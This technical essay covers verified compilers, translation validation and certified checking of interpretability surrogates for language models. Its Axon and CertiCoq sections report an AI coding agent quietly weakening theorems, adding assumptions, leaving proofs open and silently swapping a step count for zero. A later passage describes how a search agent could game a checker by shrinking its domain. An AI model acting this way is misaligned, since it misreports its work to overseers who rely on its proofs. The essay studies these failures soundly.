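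Tristan and Leroy call this theorem trivial, but it means the compiler has to meet almost no constraints. The compiler can be a black box written in any programming language. It can use heuristics or random choices that usually work, since the validator will catch the rare failures. Nobody has to prove that the compiler terminates.

Neither theorem guarantees that the translator will produce an output. As Leroy notes, a compiler that rejects every program is verified but useless. Totality, meaning that the translator produces an output for every acceptable input, needs a separate proof.

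### How a validator compares two programs

Tristan and Leroy built their validators for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor can run more of them at once. They used symbolic execution, which runs a block of code on names instead of numbers. After the instructions z := x + y and t := z × y, for example, z holds x₀ + y₀ and t holds (x₀ + y₀) × y₀, where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values of x and y. If two blocks leave the same expression in every variable, they end in the same state whenever both finish.

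The instructions `x := x / 0` followed by `x := 1` leave the same final expressions as `x := 1` alone, but they crash. The validator therefore also collects the operations that must succeed in each block, and it accepts the new block only if all of its collected operations also appear in the old block's collection.

Designing and proving two such validators took one person-year and about 11,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about two thirds of them proofs. One of the validators caught a bug in Tristan and Leroy's own scheduler. On most test programs, validation took about as long as scheduling or a few times longer, but on an encryption program it took around ten times as long, partly because the validator compares expressions as trees, and a tree can double in size with each instruction. They knew of a better data structure, but Coq had no library for it.

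A validator can also reject correct code. No program can decide p ≈ q for all pairs, so a sound general validator, meaning one that misses no errors, must raise some false alarms. Necula (2000) built a validator for the GNU C compiler with about the effort of writing one compiler pass. Without help from the optimiser, it used heuristics to infer what the optimiser had done. It slowed compilation by a factor of four and occasionally rejected a correct translation because it could not show that the translation was correct. A certificate avoids some of this guesswork, because the optimiser can record what it did and why the result is correct.

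### CompCert and seL4

CompCert, the verified compiler that Leroy describes, translates a large subset of C into PowerPC machine code. It has 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Because ≈ is transitive, the proofs of the passes combine into a proof of the whole compiler. The work took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. Compilation algorithms make up 14 per cent of the lines, language definitions 10 per cent, and proofs 76 per cent.

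Even so, CompCert leaves some of its code unproved and checks that code's output on every run. One pass assigns the program's many temporary variables to a few hardware registers. Two variables interfere if the program may need both at the same time, so they must go in different places. Finding a good assignment amounts to colouring a graph so that no two connected nodes share a colour, which is a hard search problem. Checking a colouring is easy because it only requires comparing the two ends of each connection. CompCert therefore finds the colouring with unproved code, checks it with a small verified checker, and stops compiling if the check fails.

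The proof of this pass relates the values in the two programs while they run. If φ(r) is the register or memory slot that replaces variable r, the proof requires φ(r) to hold the same value as r only where r is live, meaning the program may still read its value. A dead variable's value can no longer affect the program, so the compiler may reuse its register or slot.

In *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel point out that checking each run also avoids "freezing" the translator's design after verification. A proof about a compiler covers only one version of it. With a validator, developers can change the compiler as long as the validator can still check the result.

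One chain can also use both methods. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its C source code meets a specification. But the processor runs machine code, which comes from an ordinary compiler that has not been proved correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) extended the chain to this machine code in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. According to slides from the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, in this type of check one tool converts the C code into a graph, another converts the decompiled machine code into a second graph, and SMT solvers look for a difference between the two. The conversion into graphs has no proof, so it belongs to the trusted base, as do the solvers.

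The upper link of this chain is a laborious proof about one program, and the lower link is an automatic check that developers can repeat whenever they change compiler settings. The two links combine only if both use the same definition of what the C code means. If an ambiguous construct has one meaning in the proof and another in the check, both links can hold while the binary violates the specification. seL4 is also a closer analogy for a neural network than CompCert is, because trusting one kernel doesn't require a theorem about all C programs, just as explaining one network doesn't require a theorem about all networks.

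### Axon, a compiler written and proved by an AI agent

All of this earlier work dates from when people wrote proofs by hand. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote from scratch in 34 days, including all the proofs, under one person's supervision. Axon compiles a simple language modelled on Fortran into ARM assembly. It contains about 38,000 lines of Lean, about 31,000 of them theorems and proofs.

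Two passes have proofs that cover every input program. The first flattens nested expressions into simple instructions, and the second turns those instructions into assembly. Rinard's reasons for proving them are that the agent had to write these passes only once and that their proofs are long but routine case analyses, which suit current agents. Another reason is that proving the passes made it possible to prove a totality theorem, which states that every well-formed program compiles. That theorem would have been practically unprovable if a checker could reject the output of either pass.

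The optimisations between those two passes use credible compilation because they change often during development and proving them correct directly would need much more theory. Each optimisation outputs a new program and a certificate made of invariants, which are statements that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. An invariant can concern one program, such as "x equals 5 here", or relate the two, such as "x in the new program equals y in the old one here". A verified checker confirms the invariants. If it cannot, the compiler discards the optimisation and keeps the program it already had, whereas CompCert stops in the corresponding situation. Axon can continue because an optimisation starts and ends in the same language, so the unoptimised program is always available as a fallback and the compiler remains total.

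The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and over 4,500 lines of proof, far more than the roughly 1,350 lines in all the optimisations it checks. Its benefit comes when the optimisations change. For example, the agent suggested a new heuristic for choosing registers, which made some programs up to 1.85 times faster. The agent implemented it in minutes, no proof had to change, and Rinard never looked at the code.

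An unsound optimisation can still be useful under this scheme. An early version of one optimisation assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that constant throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets the variable to two different constants, so the optimisation could not have been proved correct for all programs. The checker rejected the certificate in such cases, but it accepts the optimisation in the more common case of a single constant, where the assumption holds.

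Proving the other passes correct exposed errors that tests might well have missed. For example, in one case the compiler generated no code for copying a floating-point number from memory to a register, and the proof failed until the agent added that code.

But one serious bug was of a type that proofs can easily miss. The compiler was storing values in register x18, which is an ordinary register in the hardware but which Apple's macOS reserves for its own use. Axon's formal model describes the hardware and not the operating system, so it had no obvious place for this rule. The theorem about the model could therefore have been true even while the compiler had this bug, which came to light when a test program gave a wrong answer.

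The agent's behavior when it got stuck is more worrying. Rinard reports that it sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion unprompted, added assumptions to the statement, or left part of a proof open and argued that this was acceptable. A proof assistant cannot catch the first two, since the weaker theorem is still a theorem. Somebody has to read the final statements and the definitions they depend on. In Axon, those definitions include about 200 lines for the source language and 500 for the machine, and the unproved parser and printer add over 1,200 more. Rinard scanned them and found them plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. If Axon still has a flaw, I would look for it there before the 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs.

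### The same optimisations, checked and proved

In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard measured the difference in effort. He had Claude Code build three simple optimisations in Axon twice, first with certificates and then with full proofs. One removes code that can never run, another removes assignments whose values are never read, and the third, constant propagation, computes whatever it can in advance.

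| Optimisation | Agent's time: checked | Agent's time: proved | Supervisor's prompts: checked | Supervisor's prompts: proved | Lines of proof added: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 1 | 21 | 4,348 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7 | 37 | 8,158 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 15 | 59 | 6,131 |

The proved versions took 8 to 20 times as long as the checked versions. The ratio falls to about 4 if the checked versions' time includes the improvements they required to the checker. Neither figure includes the work of building the original checker, which already existed. But its 4,500 lines of proof are about as many as the agent needed to prove the removal of unreachable code alone, so by that measure the checker soon saves more work than it took to build.

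The agent again tried to prove easier theorems. It first replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them, because removing them would have complicated the proof. For dead assignments, it first handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. It also treated an assignment as dead only if nothing in the program read the variable, which is true of far fewer assignments. Rinard had to push it over several sessions to do the full job.

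Some of the agent's shortcuts left its "verified" optimisation relying on small verified validators, which check an algorithm's result, instead of a proof that the algorithm is correct. The agent added a test of the result of its search for reachable code, and skipped the optimisation if the test failed, instead of proving the search correct. Later, it replaced a slow analysis with a faster algorithm that it could not immediately prove correct, so it added a pass to confirm the answer.

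The proved versions were also slower to run, because the agent chose simple data structures that are easy to reason about. On the largest benchmark, proved constant propagation took about 4.1 seconds, while the checked version took 0.43 seconds, including the check. On small programs, though, the proved version was often faster because it had no check to run. For these optimisations, checking certificates took much longer than optimising. In the full compiler, checking takes 90 per cent or more of the time for the lighter optimisations but under 2 per cent for register allocation, the most complex one.

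The ratios come from one supervisor working with one agent on three easy optimisations, so they are only a rough guide. Rinard expects a wider gap for harder optimisations. That seems right, since the proofs grow as the algorithms get more sophisticated, while a certificate only has to justify the result.

### When the proofs are cheap

Two other projects from early 2026 show how much easier proof has become, one for each approach. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (2026) uses credible compilation, with a language model as the translator. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on program verification from Rocq (formerly Coq) into Lean. For each statement, a tool reads the Rocq version and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. A model then writes the Lean version and a proof of that theorem, and a grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem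 and relies on no extra assumptions. If anything fails, the model tries again.

The models completed 1,237 statements, or 97 per cent, without help. Six hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The result contains about 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of proof, compared with 6,000 lines in the original.

Theorem Labs estimates that this would have taken people 2.75 years and that the models were over 350 times faster. I would treat that speedup with caution. Most of the 2.75 years comes from a historical rate of 2,558 verified lines per person-year. According to the write-up, this rate applies to the lines of proof, but at that rate the 215,000 lines of proof would take 84 years. The 6,000 original lines would take about 2.3 years. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building the generator and the grader.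 Still, nobody would have written 215,000 lines of proof by hand for a textbook.

Translating one statement at a time made a large difference. Over 90 per cent of the statements depend on earlier ones. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies. When models instead received fixed, verified translations of the earlier statements, they had to translate only the new one.

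CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own programming language, shows the same change for proofs about a translator. One of its passes rewrites programs so that every intermediate result has a name. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code prove this pass correct. The proof has 7,783 lines and took about 96 hours of elapsed time. Experts had earlier spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a closely related pass, and the agent used it as a template. The template mattered, since the agent had stalled when asked to complete an abandoned human attempt. Paraskevopoulou kept no record of the human hours, so the amount of supervision is unknown.

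The theorem covers only programs that terminate. The earlier proof also covered programs that run forever, using a technique that requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. The new pass can break this requirement, since applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two after compilation. The agent found this counterexample, but it also removed the step count from the theorem without saying so and put a zero in its place. The change was discovered when the top-level theorem required the stronger version.

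An end-to-end theorem offers some protection against weakened links. If a lemma in the middle is too weak, the proof of the final theorem fails, so nobody has to read the lemma to find out. The final theorem has no such check, so people still have to read its statement and every definition it uses. That is a better use of their time than reading proofs, but it only works if the links combine into one machine-checked theorem. If each link is a separate result in a separate format, somebody has to inspect them all.

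There is still reason to prefer checking each translation even when proofs are easy to produce. Easier proofs make it practical to prove simple translators correct, including some that nobody would have tried to verify before. But a proof about a translator still has to follow its algorithm, so it breaks when the algorithm changes. And a translator that is sometimes wrong can't be proved correct.

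### Discovery is a search, so check what it finds

The procedures that produce surrogates and circuits are in that last position. Let Discover be a procedure that takes a network M and a declared domain D and returns a circuit C. To be a verified translator, it would need this theorem:

For all M, D and C: if Discover(M, D) = C, then d(C, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D.

There is no reason to expect this to be true for the method of Gao and colleagues, because its pruning step only has to bring an average error below a threshold. It is easy to prove the weaker theorem that whenever the search succeeds, the circuit's average error on the prompts used is below the threshold, but this only restates the condition for stopping.

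One could add a last step to Discover that rejects any circuit that disagrees with the network somewhere in D. The theorem would then be provable, and the entire proof would concern the last step. This is the construction of Tristan and Leroy. The useful theorem is therefore about a checker:

For all M, C, D and c, if Check(M, C, D, c) = true, then d(C, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D.

This theorem holds whether the circuit comes from pruning, a person's guess or an AI agent that tried a thousand ideas. Methods for finding circuits change constantly, but the checker depends only on how networks of a given type compute their outputs. Its proof would need to be updated for a new kind of attention layer, but not for a new way of finding circuits.

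Parts of this already exist. Somani uses a solver to search for an input on which a program and a circuit disagree. This is translation validation for one link in the chain, though the solver, which acts as the validator, has not itself been proved correct. BlockCert has certificates and an independent checker, but only for measurements on recorded prompts.

In one respect, checking a translation is easier here than for compilers. Programs can loop forever, so no validator can decide every case. A network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length, so running it on every possible input would always show whether the translation is correct. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. A checker that cannot run every input has to rely on bounds, and it will reject correct circuits when the bounds are too loose. I expect this to be the main limitation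 in practice. Writing a sound checker and proving it correct is feasible, but the checker may accept very few circuits from a large model.

Certificates can reduce the computation that checking requires. The discovery procedure could supply a division of D into regions, or a range for each neuron in each region, and the checker would only have to confirm it. Finding a good division may take a lot of trial and error, but that search stays outside the trusted base.

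A certificate can also contain part of the explanation. Axon's relational invariants connect a variable in one program to a variable in the other at a given point. The corresponding statement for the quotation-mark circuit would be: "after the first MLP layer, the type signal at the opening mark is positive exactly when the program's variable holds a double mark." If a checker confirms such statements from layer to layer, it shows that the network carries the information that the program uses, at the place where the explanation locates it. (Other proofs use an explanation to shorten an argument about the original weights, without a separate surrogate to compare.)

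Axon's fallback also applies here. If a program meant to replace an attention head fails its check, the researcher can keep the original head. The model then behaves as before, and the explanation has a gap in a known place, which is much better than a complete explanation that is wrong somewhere.

For a few links, the translator is worth proving correct. One is the step that turns a distilled program into a formula for a solver. This step is fixed and mechanical, and a mistake in it would affect every result that relies on it. Rinard's reasons for proving Axon's first and last passes correct also apply here.

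### What an explanation may leave out

The comparison with compilers fails because ≈ means something different for explanations. A programming language's definition settles what a program does, apart from possible disputes about details, and the compiled code has to reproduce everything a user could observe. People want an explanation to leave things out, because one that reproduced everything a network does would usually be as hard to read as the network.

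Compilers also leave things out, but only things that cannot affect the program's behavior. CompCert, for example, may forget the value of a dead variable because nothing later depends on it. Nodes outside a circuit, by contrast, usually change the logits a little, and on some prompts they may change them a lot. So a researcher has to declare which differences to ignore, perhaps those in the logits of every token except the two quotation marks, or those on inputs with more than one string. The researcher cannot tell from the network's arithmetic whether this choice is right.

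A poor choice of D can make a correct proof useless. If D contains only prompts that open with a double mark, and the network closes them all correctly, the program "always answer with a double mark" passes any sound checker. Theorem Labs faced a similar problem when they defined a correct translation. Under the usual notion of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent, so "True" would have been an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". They therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond. This one requirement could cover all 1,276 statements because a translation is supposed to keep everything in the original. For explanations, a general definition can fix the form of the claim, but D and d still depend on the behaviour being explained.

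This matters more when an AI agent does the searching. In Rinard's experiments, the agent repeatedly reduced what an optimisation did until the proof became easy. An agent looking for explanations that pass a checker could do the same by shrinking the domain D, dropping awkward prompts or switching to a weaker measure of agreement, and every certificate it produced would still be valid. The person who wants the explanation should therefore fix the domain and the measure before the search begins, and prevent the agent from changing them. If the agent can only prove something narrower, it should report what share of the intended inputs the narrower claim covers. It is also useful to run the same check on a trivial program that always gives the same answer, because if that program passes, we have learned very little about the network from the check.

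## How closely does a surrogate follow the model it replaces?

For a language model in ordinary use, the first link of the chain usually connects the network to a surrogate, a replacement network that researchers build from sparsely active features and fit to one part of the model. Most published measurements of how closely the surrogate follows the model are averages over ordinary text, not bounds over a declared domain. Even the average gap is large enough that researchers correct the surrogate separately for each prompt.

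### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector h from the residual stream and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The encoder matrix W_enc turns h into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. The function φ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec adds up one vector for each feature that remains active. The simplest φ, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU also sets positive numbers below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines an autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In this case, h has 768 entries and there are 24,576 features. On average, about 74 features were active at layer 6 in the paper's test sentences.

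A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer, h′, and tries to reproduce the layer's output:

TC(h′) = W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′)

A transcoder can replace the computation that produces a value, while an autoencoder rewrites the value after the network has computed it. A researcher can therefore use a transcoder to follow the effect of one feature on a later one without going through the original neurons.

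Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the vector of feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ_ℓ and the true output y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

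### Running the replacement on its own

The most direct test is to replace every MLP with its reconstruction, leave the attention layers unchanged, and run the resulting model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

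The reconstruction errors look much better than this because they were measured with each layer receiving the original model's activations. They averaged about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, with 235. In the full replacement, each layer receives reconstructions unlike its training data, so the errors compound. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same risk for an image generator with 32 replaced MLPs, where small errors in each block can add up to a substantial drift in the picture.

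### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model. They run the original model once, record the error e = y − ŷ at every layer and token position, and add each e back as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The corrected model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly.

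Any surrogate would pass this test. If a transcoder always returned zero, the error term e would equal y, and the corrected model would still match the original perfectly while explaining nothing. The match follows from arithmetic alone, so it is no evidence for the features. It is also claimed for only one prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to the input. Barez and colleagues report an exact match with the corrections and agreement on about half of the prompts without them.

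The correction also stops working when someone intervenes on the model. Suppose the input to an MLP changes from x to x + d. The original then outputs y(x + d), while the corrected surrogate outputs ŷ(x + d) + e(x). The difference between them is

e(x + d) − e(x)

A large error does no harm here if it stays constant, but even a small error does harm if it varies quickly. A low average reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that interventions on the surrogate predict the effects of the same interventions on the network.

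Ameisen and colleagues measured this by perturbing the surrogate and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The largest transcoders matched the direction slightly less well than smaller ones, although they reconstructed activations better.

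The surrogate agrees better with the model over short distances. When the researchers ablated features on 20 prompts, the surrogate's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Part of this agreement is automatic, because with frozen attention the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the prediction. Such a test is informative because it also shows whether the effects further along the path appear.

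### Attribution graphs

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the φ in each feature. The input to each φ is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph shows these sums for one prompt. It has a node for each token embedding, active feature, error vector and candidate output. The weight of the edge from node s to node t is the activation of s times the connection weight between them.

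The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found features for the word "Digital" that feed features for saying a D, similar paths from "Analytics" and "Group", and features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The graph also contains error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

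Two scores measure how often that happens. The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token of the prompt rather than at an error node. At each step, the walk chooses among a node's incoming edges in proportion to their absolute weights. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, weighted towards influential nodes. If features and tokens supplied 90 per cent of every node's input, the completeness score would be 0.9, but a walk of five steps would avoid all error nodes only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time.

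On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features help by shortening the paths. On a question about capital cities, they cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 and replaced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers with features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits it.

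Average scores also don't show where the errors occur. In one attempted jailbreak, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features associated with refusal but could not trace where they came from. A surrogate trained on typical text is likely to reconstruct unusual inputs like this badly, and these are the inputs a safety auditor most wants explained.

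### What pruning, grouping and frozen attention leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a full graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output, and then the most influential edges between them. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. If removed nodes count as errors, pruning had the following effect on the graph for another acronym prompt.

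| Share of influence kept (roughly) | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are a lot to read, so the researchers group features that play similar roles. For example, the acronym graph has three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. They group the features by hand because none of the automated methods they tried was good enough. Their published diagrams show only some of these groups, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour those groups account for, since the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts. The scores therefore apply to an earlier artifact in the chain, not to the diagram that people read.

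With attention frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. No error node records this omission, and a graph could have perfect scores despite it. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph for the next word has edges from the first "Sally" but does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. In the quotation-mark circuit, a graph of this kind would show the type signal arriving at the last position but omit half of the mechanism, the detector signal that makes the head attend to the opening mark.

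### The same gap in 2026

Newer surrogates still don't fully match the models they replace. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model with 8 billion parameters. Their best transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, with 360 features active per token across all layers, and leaves 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. On 100 prompts, its average completeness score was 0.902 and its average replacement score was 0.617, so nearly two fifths of the influence traces back to error nodes.

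The errors are largest in the middle of the model. When each layer had exactly ten active features, the unexplained share was over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19 and under 4 per cent in the last layer. Letting the transcoder distribute its 360 features freely across layers reduced the share in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained share falls slowly as features are added, in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features (2^(1/0.16)). This figure is an extrapolation, because they fitted the law over only a fourfold range of m, but it suggests that adding features alone will not make these surrogates nearly exact.

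Agreement can be much higher on some sets of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the surrogate for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the model's top token in 98.7 per cent of cases, using 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. The models, surrogates and prompts all differ from those behind Anthropic's 50 per cent, so the two results don't conflict.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a surrogate can reconstruct activations well and still be a poor replacement. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and passed the result through one trained matrix. This left far more variance unexplained than a transcoder does, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than a transcoder does, as measured by KL divergence. The comparison slightly favours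 the neurons, because the researchers trained the matrix partly on KL divergence. Still, some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently has little effect on the output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, so the difference between the two Jacobians is the rate at which e changes in the formula above. At layer 22, their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, and other layers gave similar results. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. When they trained a second transcoder from a different random start, only about 22,000 of a million features had a close match in the other one. Two surrogates that reconstruct the same layer equally well can therefore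 have largely different features.

One response is to split up the model's own weights instead of fitting new functions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to the original, with a remainder for whatever the pieces miss. They train the division so that removing the pieces the model does not need on a given input preserves the output, even when an adversary chooses which of those pieces to remove. So far they have applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. An adversary finds worse cases than random sampling does, but its failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

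### A bound for a whole box of inputs

Ladner and Althoff ask for such a proof. They start with a sentence from Wikipedia, choose a target word with several meanings, and generate paraphrases at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the target with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before it, and for a major one a language model rephrases the sentence. They run all the paraphrases through the model and record the vector at the target word in each layer. Each layer's declared domain, H, is the smallest box that contains that layer's vectors, with one interval for each coordinate.

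A surrogate is δ-equivalent to the model on H if, for every h in H,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of v. No coordinate of the reconstruction may be wrong by more than δ anywhere in the box. Since δ bounds a vector at one layer, it does not by itself guarantee the model's decision.

To check the property, they build a difference network, f(h) = MLP(h) − TC(h), which sends the same input through both branches and subtracts the results. They give this network to CORA, a bound-propagating verifier. Within the box, CORA replaces each nonlinear function by a straight line plus an interval that covers the deviation from it. This gives

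MLP(H) ⊆ M₁H + I₁ and TC(H) ⊆ M₂H + I₂

f(H) ⊆ (M₁ − M₂)H + (I₁ − I₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are matrices and I₁ and I₂ are boxes of possible errors. If the two branches respond to the input in nearly the same way, M₁ and M₂ nearly cancel. Bounding each branch separately and then subtracting would lose this, just as simple interval arithmetic does with two equal neurons.

The calculation stays manageable despite the large number of features because M₂ is the product of the decoder, a diagonal matrix of slopes and the encoder. For GPT-2, M₂ has only 768 rows and 768 columns, even with 24,576 features in between. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Searching for the smallest δ that CORA can confirm gives an upper bound on the true worst case, and a separate search for bad points in the box gives a lower bound.

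Ladner and Althoff certified a δ below 1 for GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1. The upper and lower bounds both rise with depth in GPT-2 and the other models tested: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Loose verification cannot fully explain the rise, because the lower bound comes from actual points in the box. They conclude that surrogates for late layers are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

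That conclusion needs a qualification because δ is an absolute distance. Ameisen and colleagues note that residual stream vectors grow exponentially with depth in many models, including GPT-2. In such models, δ would rise with depth even if the surrogate's relative error were the same at every layer. Zhuo and colleagues found that relative errors in Qwen3 peak in the middle layers and then fall.

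### Do the same features stay active?

Ladner and Althoff also compare the 20 most active features at the original sentence with the 20 most active at another point in the box. They measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical, and 0.33 if they share ten of their 20 features. They search for the point in the box where the index is lowest. The table gives the average over layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

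| Model and surrogate | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |

Across all five model families, the averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for minor paraphrases and from 0.13 to 0.54 for major ones. An average of 0.13 corresponds to about five shared features out of 20.

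These results apply to points in a box, and real sentences may not reach all of those points. If two paraphrases produced the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which neither sentence produces. In 768 or more dimensions, almost all of the box consists of such mixtures. This weakens the paper's most striking example, which concerns the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". One permitted change is from "someone" to "somebody". Four features with biological labels disappear from the top eight at a point that the search found inside the box, but the example does not show that writing "somebody" would remove them.

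A change in the features may also be correct. Ladner and Althoff report that the model itself changes its next token on 21 per cent of minor paraphrases, and a faithful surrogate should reflect whatever changed inside the model. A surrogate that activated the same features on every input would score a perfect overlap of 1 and be worthless. The overlap is therefore informative only when δ is also small.

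### Training the surrogate for the verifier

Standard training rewards accurate reconstruction at the original sentence. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that also penalises the volume of the set of possible errors over the box. This reduced the certified upper bound on δ by about 90 per cent. The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, with about 14 active features per sentence at the target word instead of 74.

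The bound is still large. With the same training method and layer, the median certified δ was about 50, while the boxes had a median radius of about 0.7. The training also loosened the bound near the original sentence. For boxes with a radius of 0.01, the retrained autoencoder's median bound was about 30, compared with 11 for the standard one.

The features remained unstable as well. To certify that a feature stays in the top 20, the verifier computes the range of each feature's input to φ over the box. The feature is safe if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. (With an average of 14 active features, some of those top-20 lists must contain features that are not active at all.)

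Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute this to the model's own fragility, given the 21 per cent. But the next token stayed the same on the other 79 per cent, so fragility can hardly be the whole explanation. The test is also pessimistic, because the box contains many vectors that no paraphrase produces and each rival feature may take its highest value at a different point. The true number of stable features could be much higher than three, but nobody can certify a higher number with these bounds.

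### Joining the layers with boxes

Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose a chain of boxes. The first box contains the embeddings of all permitted synonym combinations. For each block (an attention layer and an MLP layer), the verifier computes a set that contains every possible output. If each block's set lies inside the next block's input box, every permitted paraphrase stays inside the boxes throughout the model. The bounds on δ would then apply to all these paraphrases at every layer.

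The scheme is still incomplete because the boxes after the first come from samples. The researchers run a number of paraphrases and draw each later box around the vectors they observe, instead of propagating the first box through the model. A combination of synonyms they did not run may therefore produce a vector outside the box, where no theorem applies. Propagating the boxes is possible in principle, but the bounds for attention layers often become too loose to be useful. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the researchers' boxes are about five times too small for the containment argument.

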